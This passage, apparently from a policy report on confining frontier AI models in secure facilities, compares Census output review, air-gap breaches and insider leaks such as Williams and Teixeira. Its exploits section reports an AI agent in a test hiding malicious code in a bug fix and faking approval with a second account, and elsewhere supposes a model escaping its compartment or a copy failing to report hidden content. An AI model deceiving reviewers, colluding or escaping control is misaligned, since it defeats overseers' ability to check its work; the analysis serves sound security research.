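FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) tells researchers to allow at least six weeks for ordinary results and one week for code. The 2024 procedures gave eight weeks for results. At the data centre for US health statistics, approved results usually come back within three weeks, according to CDC's *Output Policies and Procedures*. The Census Bureau does not speed up its decisions to meet conference deadlines. It strongly discourages requests for intermediate results, and the health statistics centre refuses them. Census researchers who need to report only whether an effect is positive or negative, and whether it is statistically significant, can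 usually get approval in about a week.

Even this system depends on guesses about what attackers can do with the published numbers. At a meeting in August 2026, the Bureau's leaders acknowledged that AI tools had created new ways to re-identify people and made the risk harder to estimate (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*). One remedy is to add random noise to the results. A government order of June 2026 banned this for official statistics, but research in the centres is exempt.

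### Exploits, proteins and research ideas

Output review would be much harder for an AI facility than for census data. Census reviewers know which records they are protecting and have numerical rules for protecting them. A reviewer of AI output would have to judge what a stranger could do with new text or code. Adding noise wouldn't help much, because a software patch with a few random changes would probably stop working.

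Exploits are probably the easiest of these products to recognise, since a security specialist can read the code and run it on an isolated machine. But a useful program may also contain a harmful one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested several models with access to the live internet, including Claude Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards. According to rud.is, one AI agent tried to hide a malicious program inside a legitimate bug fix for open-source software, then used a second account to make it look as though somebody else had approved the change. This shows that a reviewer would have to be suspicious of the model as well as the engineer, even when the engineer is honest and the patch repairs the flaw. It was only an attempt, so it doesn't show that a careful reviewer would have missed the hidden program.

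A protein design is a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and even a biologist often can't tell what the protein does by reading it. Software can compare the string with known toxins, but a new design with a different sequence might do similar harm. Making and testing the protein would be more reliable, but this takes time and could be dangerous.

Reviewers can miss a valuable research idea because nothing in it looks forbidden. A note suggesting that developers swap two steps in training a model could save a competitor months of work, yet a reviewer from another field could fail to see why it matters. The Census board has a milder version of this problem. Its members know statistics but come from varied backgrounds, so FSRDC asks researchers to explain unfamiliar terms. That is sensible when the researcher is honest, but reviewers couldn't rely on an explanation written by a spy.

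Reviewers would also have too much to read. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes roughly 4,500 words a minute, while a careful reader manages perhaps 250. One user running a model constantly would therefore need about 18 reviewers reading without a break. An AI facility would have to review only finished results, as the Census Bureau does.

If reviewers cannot recognise dangerous material, the facility has to decide whether to release results they don't understand. Releasing them would reduce output review to a check for carelessness and obvious theft. Holding them back would block much of the work people came to do, probably including the most original part. The facility could compromise by restricting the form or destination of what leaves, for example by releasing a patch without the engineer's notes or sending a protein design only to one approved laboratory. Reviewers could use AI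 models to help, but a model weaker than the one that produced the result might miss something hidden in it, and a copy of the same model might not report it.

Keeping a copy of everything that leaves would help even when reviewers make mistakes. A cyberattack prepared with an AI model may involve many requests that each look innocent. According to rud.is, Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Reviewers who looked at each file on its own would miss such patterns. To catch them, they would need something like the Census Bureau's running totals, although hints about a software flaw are much harder to add up than numbers in a table.

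### What people remember

An engineer who leaves the facility remembers what they learned there. Guards can find a drive or a sheet of paper, but not the knowledge that a browser's image decoder never checks the length of a file. Passing on such a discovery takes very little information. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so 25 answers can single out one line in a program of 33 million lines. An expert who knows where to look may be able to work out the rest.

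*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post on compression, reports how much a weak AI model improved with ten bits of help. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked a stronger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and then revised it. Haiku received only the answers, one bit each. On easier tests, it then solved between 23% and 72% of the problems that it had first failed and a stronger model had solved. On harder tests, it solved between 7% and 38% of such problems.

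These figures overstate how much the ten bits helped. Haiku did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own questions. On a programming test it solved 36% of such problems alone and 38% with Opus's answers, and on a hard mathematics test it did slightly better alone. Much of the gain came from having another try. Opus made a larger difference in geometry, where its answers raised the share from 28% to 37%. The experiment is modest evidence that a few bits can carry useful knowledge from a strong model to a weak one. A human expert may learn more from such answers, because experts are often better at choosing what to ask.

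A cap on outgoing data can't protect a research insight short enough to share in conversation, and some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are that short. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research that would help an adversary build comparable models, as well as the weights, and RAND has also studied such algorithmic insights.

The Census Bureau relies on the law to stop researchers from disclosing what they remember. They take a lifelong oath of secrecy, and breaking it is punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, according to FSRDC. They may not take handwritten notes out of the room or email a remembered result, even to a Bureau employee. Outside the centre, they may not discuss unapproved results even with approved colleagues on the same project. Merely revealing that a particular company appears in the data counts as a disclosure. For the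 browser, the nearest equivalent would be revealing merely that the model had found a serious flaw, which would tell attackers that it was worth searching for one.

These rules give people strong reasons to keep quiet, but nobody at the door can check whether they do. The Bureau lets researchers keep their phones in the room, as long as they don't make calls, send messages or go online. A SCIF would not allow phones, but people would still remember what they saw there.

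Memory limits how much one person can take out of the room. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws, but an engineer might remember the details of only a handful. Confinement can therefore protect a large catalogue of flaws, or a protein sequence too long to memorize, much better than it can protect a single idea.

### Which results have to leave

Output review matters less if the results can do their job inside the facility. Four common kinds of AI work differ greatly in this respect:

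| Result | Who needs it | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Everyone who runs the program | The complete patch, as soon as possible |
| Drug candidate | Chemists, doctors and regulators | The full structure of the molecule |
| Safety test of a model | The developer or a regulator | A score, or simply a pass or fail |
| Intelligence assessment | Officials with clearances | Nothing, if they can read it on the classified network |

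A patch protects users only after they install it. If review took six weeks, as it does for Census Bureau results, criminals would have six more weeks to find the same flaw. The Bureau clears code faster than results because code without data reveals little confidential information, but here the code itself may be sensitive. Keeping the exploit inside the facility helps mainly until the patch is released, because attackers can then work backwards from the patch.

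A drug candidate also has to leave, because chemists must make the molecule and doctors must eventually test it in people. Drug development takes years, so six weeks of review would delay it relatively little. The difficulty is judging whether a molecule that strongly affects the body could also serve as a poison. A reviewer can't withhold the dangerous part of the structure, because chemists need the whole structure to make the drug.

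A safety test is easier to confine. A model's answers to questions about weapons can stay in the room, while a regulator receives only the score. This resembles the Census Bureau's faster approval for results that give only the direction and significance of an effect. Someone who sees only the score has to trust the people who ran the test, but an independent auditor could go in and read the answers. Similarly, the Bureau requires researchers to write technical reports on their methods and findings, and keeps any reports that contain confidential values on its system, where other approved researchers can use them.

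An intelligence assessment doesn't have to leave the secured network, because the officials who act on it can read it there. The same is true of much of the weapons research at Los Alamos. This helps explain why the government could put frontier models behind an air gap without first working out how to review their outputs. An AI company's customers mostly want code, designs and documents to use outside, so a reviewer would have to check almost every useful answer before it left.

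## How secrets have escaped from classified systems

Insiders caused most of the large losses that the US government has acknowledged from its classified systems. Outsiders have also managed to get malware across air gaps, but there is much less public evidence of what they took.

### Outsiders on isolated networks

In 2008, a malicious program spread through classified networks of the US military. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the program on a flash drive, which somebody connected to a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. From there it reached classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. The Pentagon banned flash drives until February 2010. *Wired* reported that the clean-up took nearly 14 months, and that some who worked on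 it doubted that foreign spies were responsible.

Lynn wrote that the program was "poised" to deliver operational plans to an adversary, but he didn't say that it had delivered any. The air gap may have helped prevent that, because a program on an isolated network can collect files but usually needs somebody to carry them off it.

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, without sending anything out. It reached the plant's control computers, which had no internet connection, and made the centrifuges spin at harmful speeds while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel,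 though neither has admitted to it. Its makers could not control it once it was inside, so they had to know in advance what equipment the plant used. They may have had an insider's help, because Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied both information and access.

An AI facility would face the same danger from whatever it lets in. An inward-only data diode could stop a program like Stuxnet from sending out the weights, but not from corrupting the model or wrecking the servers.

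In 2021, the security company ESET published a survey of 17 sets of malicious software that attackers had built over the previous 15 years to cross air gaps. All of them used USB drives. None used the more exotic methods that academics have demonstrated, such as sending data through a computer's sounds or radio emissions. To defend against malicious software, a facility probably gains more from strict control of drives than from foil in its walls. The survey is weaker evidence about eavesdropping, which may leave no program for ESET to find. It also covers only software that somebody discovered, and security companies seldom see inside isolated networks.

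AI models may make such networks easier to attack once something has crossed the gap. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official gave a more modest account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together through Project Glasswing, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody claims a real system was compromised.

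Neither account gives the model's starting point. Testers often begin with access to the network, so the exercise doesn't show that an outsider with Mythos could cross an air gap. It raises more concern about attacks from inside. A facility built to confine a model like Mythos would run it on a network that may have the kinds of flaws Mythos finds. A dishonest user, or the model acting on its own, might use one to reach another compartment.

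Attackers have had more success with government systems connected to the internet. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. In November 2026, somebody hacked an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and ODNI, but a person familiar with the matter said classified systems were unaffected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). This pattern suggests that isolation stops a good deal of remote hacking. But agencies are less likely to announce a breach of a classified system, so the real difference may be smaller than it looks.

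### Six insiders

Six cases since 2010 account for much of what the public knows about large thefts by people with access to secret US systems:

| Insider | Access | Amount taken | Time undetected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, Army intelligence analyst | Classified networks, from a base near Baghdad | More than 700,000 files | About five months | Someone she had confided in online told the authorities |
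| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Systems administrator | 1.5 million documents, by a congressional committee's count | Nearly a year | Newspapers published some of the documents |
| Harold Martin, contractor for the NSA and other agencies | Top secret systems, through a series of jobs | About 50 terabytes, not all of it classified | Up to 20 years | A tip about odd online messages, according to Politico |
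| Joshua Schulte, CIA programmer | The network where the CIA developed hacking tools | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | Almost a year | WikiLeaks published the material as "Vault 7" |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard technician | Top secret network that he helped to maintain | Hundreds of documents | More than a year | Documents he had posted in a chat group spread online |
| Peter Williams, executive at L3Harris Trenchant | "Super user" on the company's isolated network | At least eight exploit components | Two and a half years | The FBI learned that a foreign broker had some of the code |

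Schulte and Martin may each have taken more data than a frontier model's weights contain, and a cap on outgoing network traffic would have done little to stop them. The CIA developers' network was isolated from the internet, but the agency's own review of the Vault 7 theft, which Senator Ron Wyden made public in 2020, found that the network had no effective controls on removable media. Users also shared administrator passwords, and the agency had not divided most of its sensitive hacking tools into compartments, so almost anyone who worked on the network had access to its contents.

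Officials alleged serious harm in every case, but the public evidence for it varies. Prosecutors said Manning had endangered informants in Iraq and Afghanistan, but at her sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's damage review could not name anyone the Taliban had killed as a result of being identified in the files. The House Intelligence Committee wrote in 2016 that Snowden had caused "tremendous damage", mostly with files unrelated to Americans' privacy, but it published little of the evidence. Some of Snowden's files exposed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 went beyond what Congress had authorised.

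Prosecutors did not show that Martin had given his files to anyone, but they argued that keeping them at home and in a car put them within reach of foreign spies. He kept taking material until his arrest in August 2016, despite the reforms the NSA made after Snowden. The government alleged that the Vault 7 theft had damaged the CIA's ability to gather foreign intelligence and cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the theft and for possessing child sexual abuse material.

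The insiders had different motives. Manning and Snowden wanted to expose what they considered wrongdoing, Schulte had been feuding with colleagues and managers, Teixeira was showing off to friends, and Williams wanted money. A background check that looks mainly for debts and foreign contacts would have given little reason to reject several of them.

### Ignored warnings in Teixeira's unit

Teixeira was 21 when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He worked on computer systems for an intelligence wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. His job didn't require him to read intelligence reports, but he read them and posted what he found on Discord, a chat platform, including information about Ukraine's air defences and weapons supplies. Prosecutors said that releasing such material could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years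 in prison.

Colleagues had noticed his behavior months earlier, but he kept his access. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court, a supervisor saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In October he asked detailed questions at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to end his "deep dives" into such material. In January 2023 somebody again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his work.

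The Air Force's inspector general concluded that members of the unit failed to act properly on what they knew of the airman's searches, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in his chain of command knew he was passing the material on. A few people who understood the pattern better than the others deliberately withheld details because they feared security officials might "overreact". The inspector general thought a full report from any of them would probably have ended the leak several months sooner.

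The investigation also criticised weak supervision of night shifts, inconsistent definitions of "need to know", and the failure to pass on results from clearance investigations. Staff on the night shift could spend hours alone in parts of the building, and nobody monitored what they printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, relieved the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units.

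The Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force carried out a separate inspection of the group in May 2023. *Directed Inspection on 102 ISRG, Otis ANGB MA* found that the group's programmes for protecting classified information did not comply with the rules, although most members considered their security practices "rigorous". People left computers unlocked. They assumed that anyone in the building had both a clearance and a need to know, partly because they had worked together for years and trusted one another. Of 22 notebooks containing classified working papers, 18 lacked proper markings, and the unit kept no record of who knew the combinations to its safes.

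Earlier checks had missed all this. Inspectors raised no concerns about information security in October 2021, and those who conducted an inquiry into a security incident in February 2022 did not look for wider problems. The wing's own inspector general did not identify a significant deficiency until February 2023, about a year after Teixeira began posting. The rooms presumably met the usual SCIF construction standards, but accrediting a room gives little assurance about how people will behave in it a few years later. Staff at an AI facility would have the same difficulty telling a curious user from a dangerous one. People normally ask a general-purpose model about many subjects, so a user who strayed beyond their work might stand out even less than Teixeira did.

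### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Williams sold almost exactly what the engineer in the browser example would produce. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, finds unknown flaws in software and builds exploits for the United States and its close allies. It keeps the sensitive code on an air-gapped network. Williams had worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA before he joined one of the companies that became Trenchant. His "super user" access let him see all the activity, logs and data on the network, including the hacking tools, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* in Zero Day, which is based largely on court documents.

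In April 2022 he used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. He agreed a price of $240,000 for the first item. Over the next three years he took at least eight components from the network on portable storage and signed a separate contract for each, one of them worth $2 million. The contracts also included further payments for support, such as updating an exploit after the software's maker had fixed the flaw. In total the contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received about $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

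Trenchant learned of the loss in October 2024, when the FBI warned it that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams, whom the company had just promoted to general manager, supervised the person who ran the internal inquiry. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device. In February 2025, Williams told one of the company's developers by video call that he was suspended. The company later fired the developer, who told TechCrunch that colleagues said he was suspected of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser, to which he had no access. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while somebody else took the blame.

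He was still selling code in June 2025, when he signed a $500,000 contract and sent the code to the broker, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. When they asked how somebody could have taken code from an isolated network unnoticed, he described the method he had used. In August the agents confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Zero Day reported that in May the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, less than the $35 million prosecutors had wanted.

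The harm the exploits did is hard to establish. The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, said the tools would have given Russia access to "millions of digital devices". Earlier, when Williams pleaded guilty, she said attackers had probably used them against "numerous unsuspecting victims", as quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the court sealed the company's and the intelligence agencies' statements on the damage. The Treasury Department said that Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and made at least one more sale afterwards.

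Some of Trenchant's work may have reached criminals. In March 2026, Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits that both foreign spies and profit-seeking criminals had used. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported that the researchers thought it might have begun as an American tool. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch article in which two former Trenchant employees said the company had built at least part of Coruna. Nobody has publicly established that Williams was the source.

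His lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products and that the government had not classified them. If so, this was not strictly a leak of classified information, which makes it a closer parallel to facility-only use of AI, because a private company was guarding dangerous capabilities on an isolated network and choosing its own staff to run it. The air gap kept the broker off the network but did not stop an employee from taking the exploits to the broker. That employee also had the best view of the logs, and the company's inquiry reported to him.

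High pay didn't prevent the theft either. Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024. Far more people could face a similar temptation at an AI facility, because a model like Mythos would give ordinary engineers access to valuable exploits. Exploit prices might fall if such models became common, but until then a user could earn several years' salary by selling one good exploit.

After the case, some activists questioned whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, replied that governments could not realistically do all the work themselves. The NSA wants exploits it can use covertly for years, whereas the FBI may have to explain its methods in court, so the two have reasons not to share. Many smaller agencies lack the staff to build their own. Uren expected governments to ask contractors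 for stricter personnel security instead. A rule that confined AI models to government buildings would meet the same objection, because private companies have much of the expertise that makes the models useful.

### How often secrets leak

There is no official figure for the share of people with access who leak or steal secrets, so a rough estimate has to start from referrals, the cases that agencies report to the Justice Department. Intelligence agencies made 183 referrals for unauthorised disclosures from 2005 to 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hundreds of Classified Leaks Under Review by IC Inspector General*. These led to 26 investigations, which identified 14 suspects. Agencies made 334 referrals from 2017 to 2020, according to a Justice Department document that The Intercept obtained.

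Espionage for a foreign power is rarer in the public record. In a 2017 study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Courts convicted most of them, but some fled or died before trial.

In the 2010s, ODNI counted between about four and five million people who held or were eligible for clearances. Taking four million as a round number for every period gives these rates:

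| What is counted | Average per year | Per million clearance holders per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leak referrals, 2005 to 2009 | 37 | 9 |
| Leak referrals, 2017 to 2020 | 84 | 21 |
| Known espionage offenders, 1947 to 2015 | 3 | 0.8 |

If 10,000 people used a confined AI model for ten years and behaved like the average clearance holder, the facility's operators could expect one or two leak referrals. The chance of a known spy among the users would be about one in thirteen. With a million users, the operators could expect 9 to 21 referrals a year.

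These rates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Each referral is for a suspected leak, so the number of referrals may be higher or lower than the number of leakers. Many referrals concern remarks to journalists, sometimes by senior officials, which are very different from stealing a file. People who work with the most valuable secrets every day are also unlike the average clearance holder. Only around 1.3 million people held top secret clearances, and if all the leaks came from them, the rates would be three times as high.

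The number of users still matters a great deal. A facility with 200 carefully chosen people might run for decades without a known leak, while one that served every large software company would probably have leaks regularly. Supporters of confinement could fairly answer that a leak from a facility may do much less harm than an outsider could do with unrestricted access to the model.

### Leaks that nobody finds

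The true rates must be higher, because the counts include only cases that somebody noticed. In four of the six insider cases, the authorities learned of the theft because the culprit published the material or told someone about it, both of which a spy tries to avoid. The CIA acknowledged in its review of Vault 7 that if a rival state had received the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Williams's thefts came to light because brokers were trading the code. They might have gone undetected for years if the code had gone to a buyer who used it sparingly.

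Agencies also have reasons not to pursue the leaks they notice. Hundreds of people may have read a leaked report, and a trial could confirm that it was genuine or expose further secrets. In 2012, the inspector general of the intelligence agencies was reviewing 375 files on unauthorised disclosures. Most were closed cases that prosecutors could not take to court. Until about a year earlier, investigators had usually dropped such cases. The military's inspector general gave Congress an inventory of leaks of compartmented intelligence over three years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Tallies Leaks of Classified Intel*, the public version contained almost no numbers, though it attributed some of the disclosures to an unnamed senior official.

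Some spies leave almost nothing to detect. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in 2001. She generally memorised what she read at the office and typed it up at home.

Convicted spies can be a small fraction of the total. Historians got an unusually good chance to compare the spies who were caught with a fuller list from Venona, a project in which American codebreakers began to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables in the 1940s. The government kept it secret until 1995. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, in their 1999 book on the cables, counted 349 people in the United States who had secret ties to Soviet intelligence. They could identify only about half by name, and courts had convicted very few of espionage. Other historians dispute whether everyone on the list was knowingly a spy, and vetting was much looser then,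 so the ratio doesn't apply directly to a modern facility.

Theodore Hall, one of those in the cables, was a young physicist who gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s. People who want a "Manhattan Project for AI" are therefore invoking a project that failed to keep its most important secret from the Soviet Union, its main rival.

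Famous leaks have the opposite bias when people use them to judge whether secure facilities work at all. They are famous because security failed, and no comparable list exists of programmes that leaked nothing. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. Journalists had learned that a stealth aircraft existed, but its shape stayed out of public view. Many other secrets presumably lasted until they no longer mattered, and some are still secret. Six disasters among millions of clearance holders are compatible with a system that usually works, though they can't show that it does.

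A secret can stay hidden from the public and still leak to a foreign government. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes in the Second World War, and the public heard almost nothing about it until 1974. But John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. A rival state could similarly run a copy of a secured AI facility's model for decades without the public finding out.

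## What reduces leaks by insiders

Organisations have six main controls against insiders. They vet people before granting access, keep checking them afterwards, limit what each person can see, monitor what people do, require two people for sensitive actions, and set rules for those who leave. Nobody has good figures for how many leaks any of these prevents. There are too few known offenders to usefully compare workplaces with and without a control, and uncaught offenders don't appear in the data. Most of the published evidence shows only whether agencies carried out the controls they had announced. The polygraph, or lie detector, is an exception, because researchers have tested it on volunteers lying about mock crimes.

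### Screening for rare offenders

Vetting screens out people with a past that gives reason for distrust, such as fraud or hidden ties to a foreign government. It is much less effective against people who change after they join or whose motives leave no record, such as Manning's and Snowden's wish to expose wrongdoing.

Some US agencies add a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, worked out what such a test would do to 10,000 employees if 10 of them were spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. An examiner can set the test to fail people readily or only on strong signs:

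| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The sensitive setting catches 80% of spies and wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees. With 10 spies among 10,000 employees, it would catch 8 spies and wrongly fail about 1,600 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. With 1,000 spies among the 10,000, it would catch 800 and wrongly fail 1,440 loyal employees, so more than a third of those who failed would be spies. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but false alarms make up a larger share of the failures when there are fewer spies.

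The strict setting avoids most false alarms but misses eight of the ten spies. It still classifies over 99.5% of the employees correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a test catches offenders when they are rare.

Doctors often follow a positive screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Even a second, fully independent test of the same accuracy would leave about 256 loyal employees under suspicion alongside six spies. Investigators would then have to look into each of them by ordinary means. The Council recommended that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee.

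Real screening is probably less accurate than the example. All 57 studies that the Council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, where the examiner can ask whether a person took a particular file. Screening questions cover a whole career and are vaguer, so an honest person may be unsure how to answer. A trained spy may also know ways to influence the readings.

The polygraph can still be useful if people believe in it. The Council thought it probably deterred some violations and drew out some confessions, but warned that managers who trusted it too much might relax other precautions. In October 2006, the US Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using it to screen employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. US law bars most private employers from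 using lie detectors but exempts government agencies, according to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002), so AI companies mostly don't have the option.

### Checking people after they start

US agencies used to reinvestigate their cleared staff every few years. Since the end of June 2026, they have almost entirely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers search records for new problems, such as an arrest or a large debt, and alert security staff. This can uncover a problem sooner if it leaves a record. It would probably not have flagged Montes, who memorized the information she leaked.

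About 78% of the vetted federal workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting by the middle of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The Council, a group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting, still rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

The system finds things that nobody had reported. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a recruitment company's blog, puts the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter. A facility with 10,000 users could expect about 450 a year, and very few would involve spying. Someone has to check each one, and the government has struggled to keep up. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability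 Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

A backlog of unresolved alerts harms both security and honest employees. People who pose a real risk may keep their access, and contractors have complained that the alerts stopped some of their staff from moving to new posts (ExecutiveGov, September 2026). The same month, an inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security denied that the employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

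### Limiting what one person can take

Need-to-know compartments reduce the damage from a spy whom vetting has missed. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call compartments the main structural defence against an agent planted in a company by a foreign state. At the second-highest of their five levels of protection, separate encryption for each compartment would confine such an agent to one area of research. Their evidence is expert judgement from eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, and they did not measure how many leaks compartments prevent. But the scale of the Vault 7 theft, from a network with few compartments, gives the idea some support.

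Under a strict limit, the engineer in the browser example might be allowed to use the model only for work on that browser. The engineer could still sell a flaw in the browser, but could not use the model to find flaws in operating systems or power plants. Such limits are harder to keep in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Security staff at AI companies also worry that internal AI assistants could breach these limits, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

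Activity monitoring is meant to catch people who misuse access they legitimately have. On an ordinary network, security staff can look for unusual downloads or searches unrelated to a person's job. An AI facility would also have to record people's requests and the model's answers, because the model can produce a secret that no file contained before. These logs could show the engineer asking about programs outside the project, but here too, offenders are so rare that false alarms would outnumber real ones. If users made 500,000 requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have 500 false alarms a day.

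Staff behaviour can also help narrow the search. According to guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft SL5 standard, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. This fits Schulte's case better than Williams's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also require staff to take holidays and rotate duties, because irregularities may be noticed when the person who usually runs a system is away. This might have helped at Trenchant, since monitoring is unreliable when suspects can control it.

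Two-person control prevents a dishonest person from acting alone. If one person in 100,000 were willing to steal the weights and the company paired people at random, only one pair in 10 billion would consist of two such people. The real chance of theft is much higher, because conspirators can seek each other out and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Rotating partners makes collusion harder. The draft SL5 standard also suggests splitting cryptographic keys so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. Two-person control protects files much better than ideas, because the second person cannot tell what the first is memorising.

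Exit rules apply when employees leave the room and when they leave the job. Guards can search for drives at the door, and administrators can close a departing employee's accounts the same day. Participants in the RAND study thought that even amateur attackers could exploit former employees, partly because employers handle departures carelessly. A confidentiality agreement may discourage people from talking. But California, where many AI companies are based, voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can usually take the ideas they remember to another laboratory.

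### What the NSA changed after Snowden

After newspapers began publishing Snowden's files in June 2013, the NSA started 40 security measures, which it called "Secure-the-Net". Two years later, it told Congress that it had completed 34. Neuberger told AI Frontiers that the agency had introduced the two-person rule for high-risk tasks, independent audits and monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General later tested seven of the 40 measures at four sites. Its report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), found that the agency had put two into effect, partly carried out two and failed to carry out the other three effectively. The agency had created a tiered system for administrators and removed special access from some who did not need it. But it had not fully introduced technology to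 monitor people with privileged access, meaning access beyond what ordinary users have. At three of the four sites, auditors found unlocked server racks or other unsecured equipment in rooms that the two-person rule was supposed to protect.

The other two failures were in reducing the number of trusted people. The NSA had planned to cut both its privileged users and its data transfer agents, who may move files on removable media, but it did not know how many of either it had. Staff had kept the list of transfer agents by hand, and the file had become corrupted. The agency made people reapply, declared that the numbers had fallen, and then let them rise. It couldn't give the auditors records of how many people had lost access.

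The auditors chose these seven measures because they considered them especially important for security, so the results may not represent all 40. The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that nobody could eliminate the risk from insiders. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk, but said it should have planned the work and defined what would count as completing it.

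In 2018, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not carried out plans for multi-person control of data centres and equipment rooms, according to a news article reproduced on the Interesting People mailing list. If an agency with the NSA's money, legal powers and recent experience needed more than five years to control access to its server rooms, an AI company should not assume that it could do so in a few months.

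### How risk grows with the number of users

Suppose that each user has the same yearly probability *p* of leaking something, and that one user's behaviour tells us nothing about another's. The chance that a given user does not leak is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* users leaks is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an illustrative *p* of 1 in 100,000, close to the rate of official leak referrals in the late 2000s, the results are:

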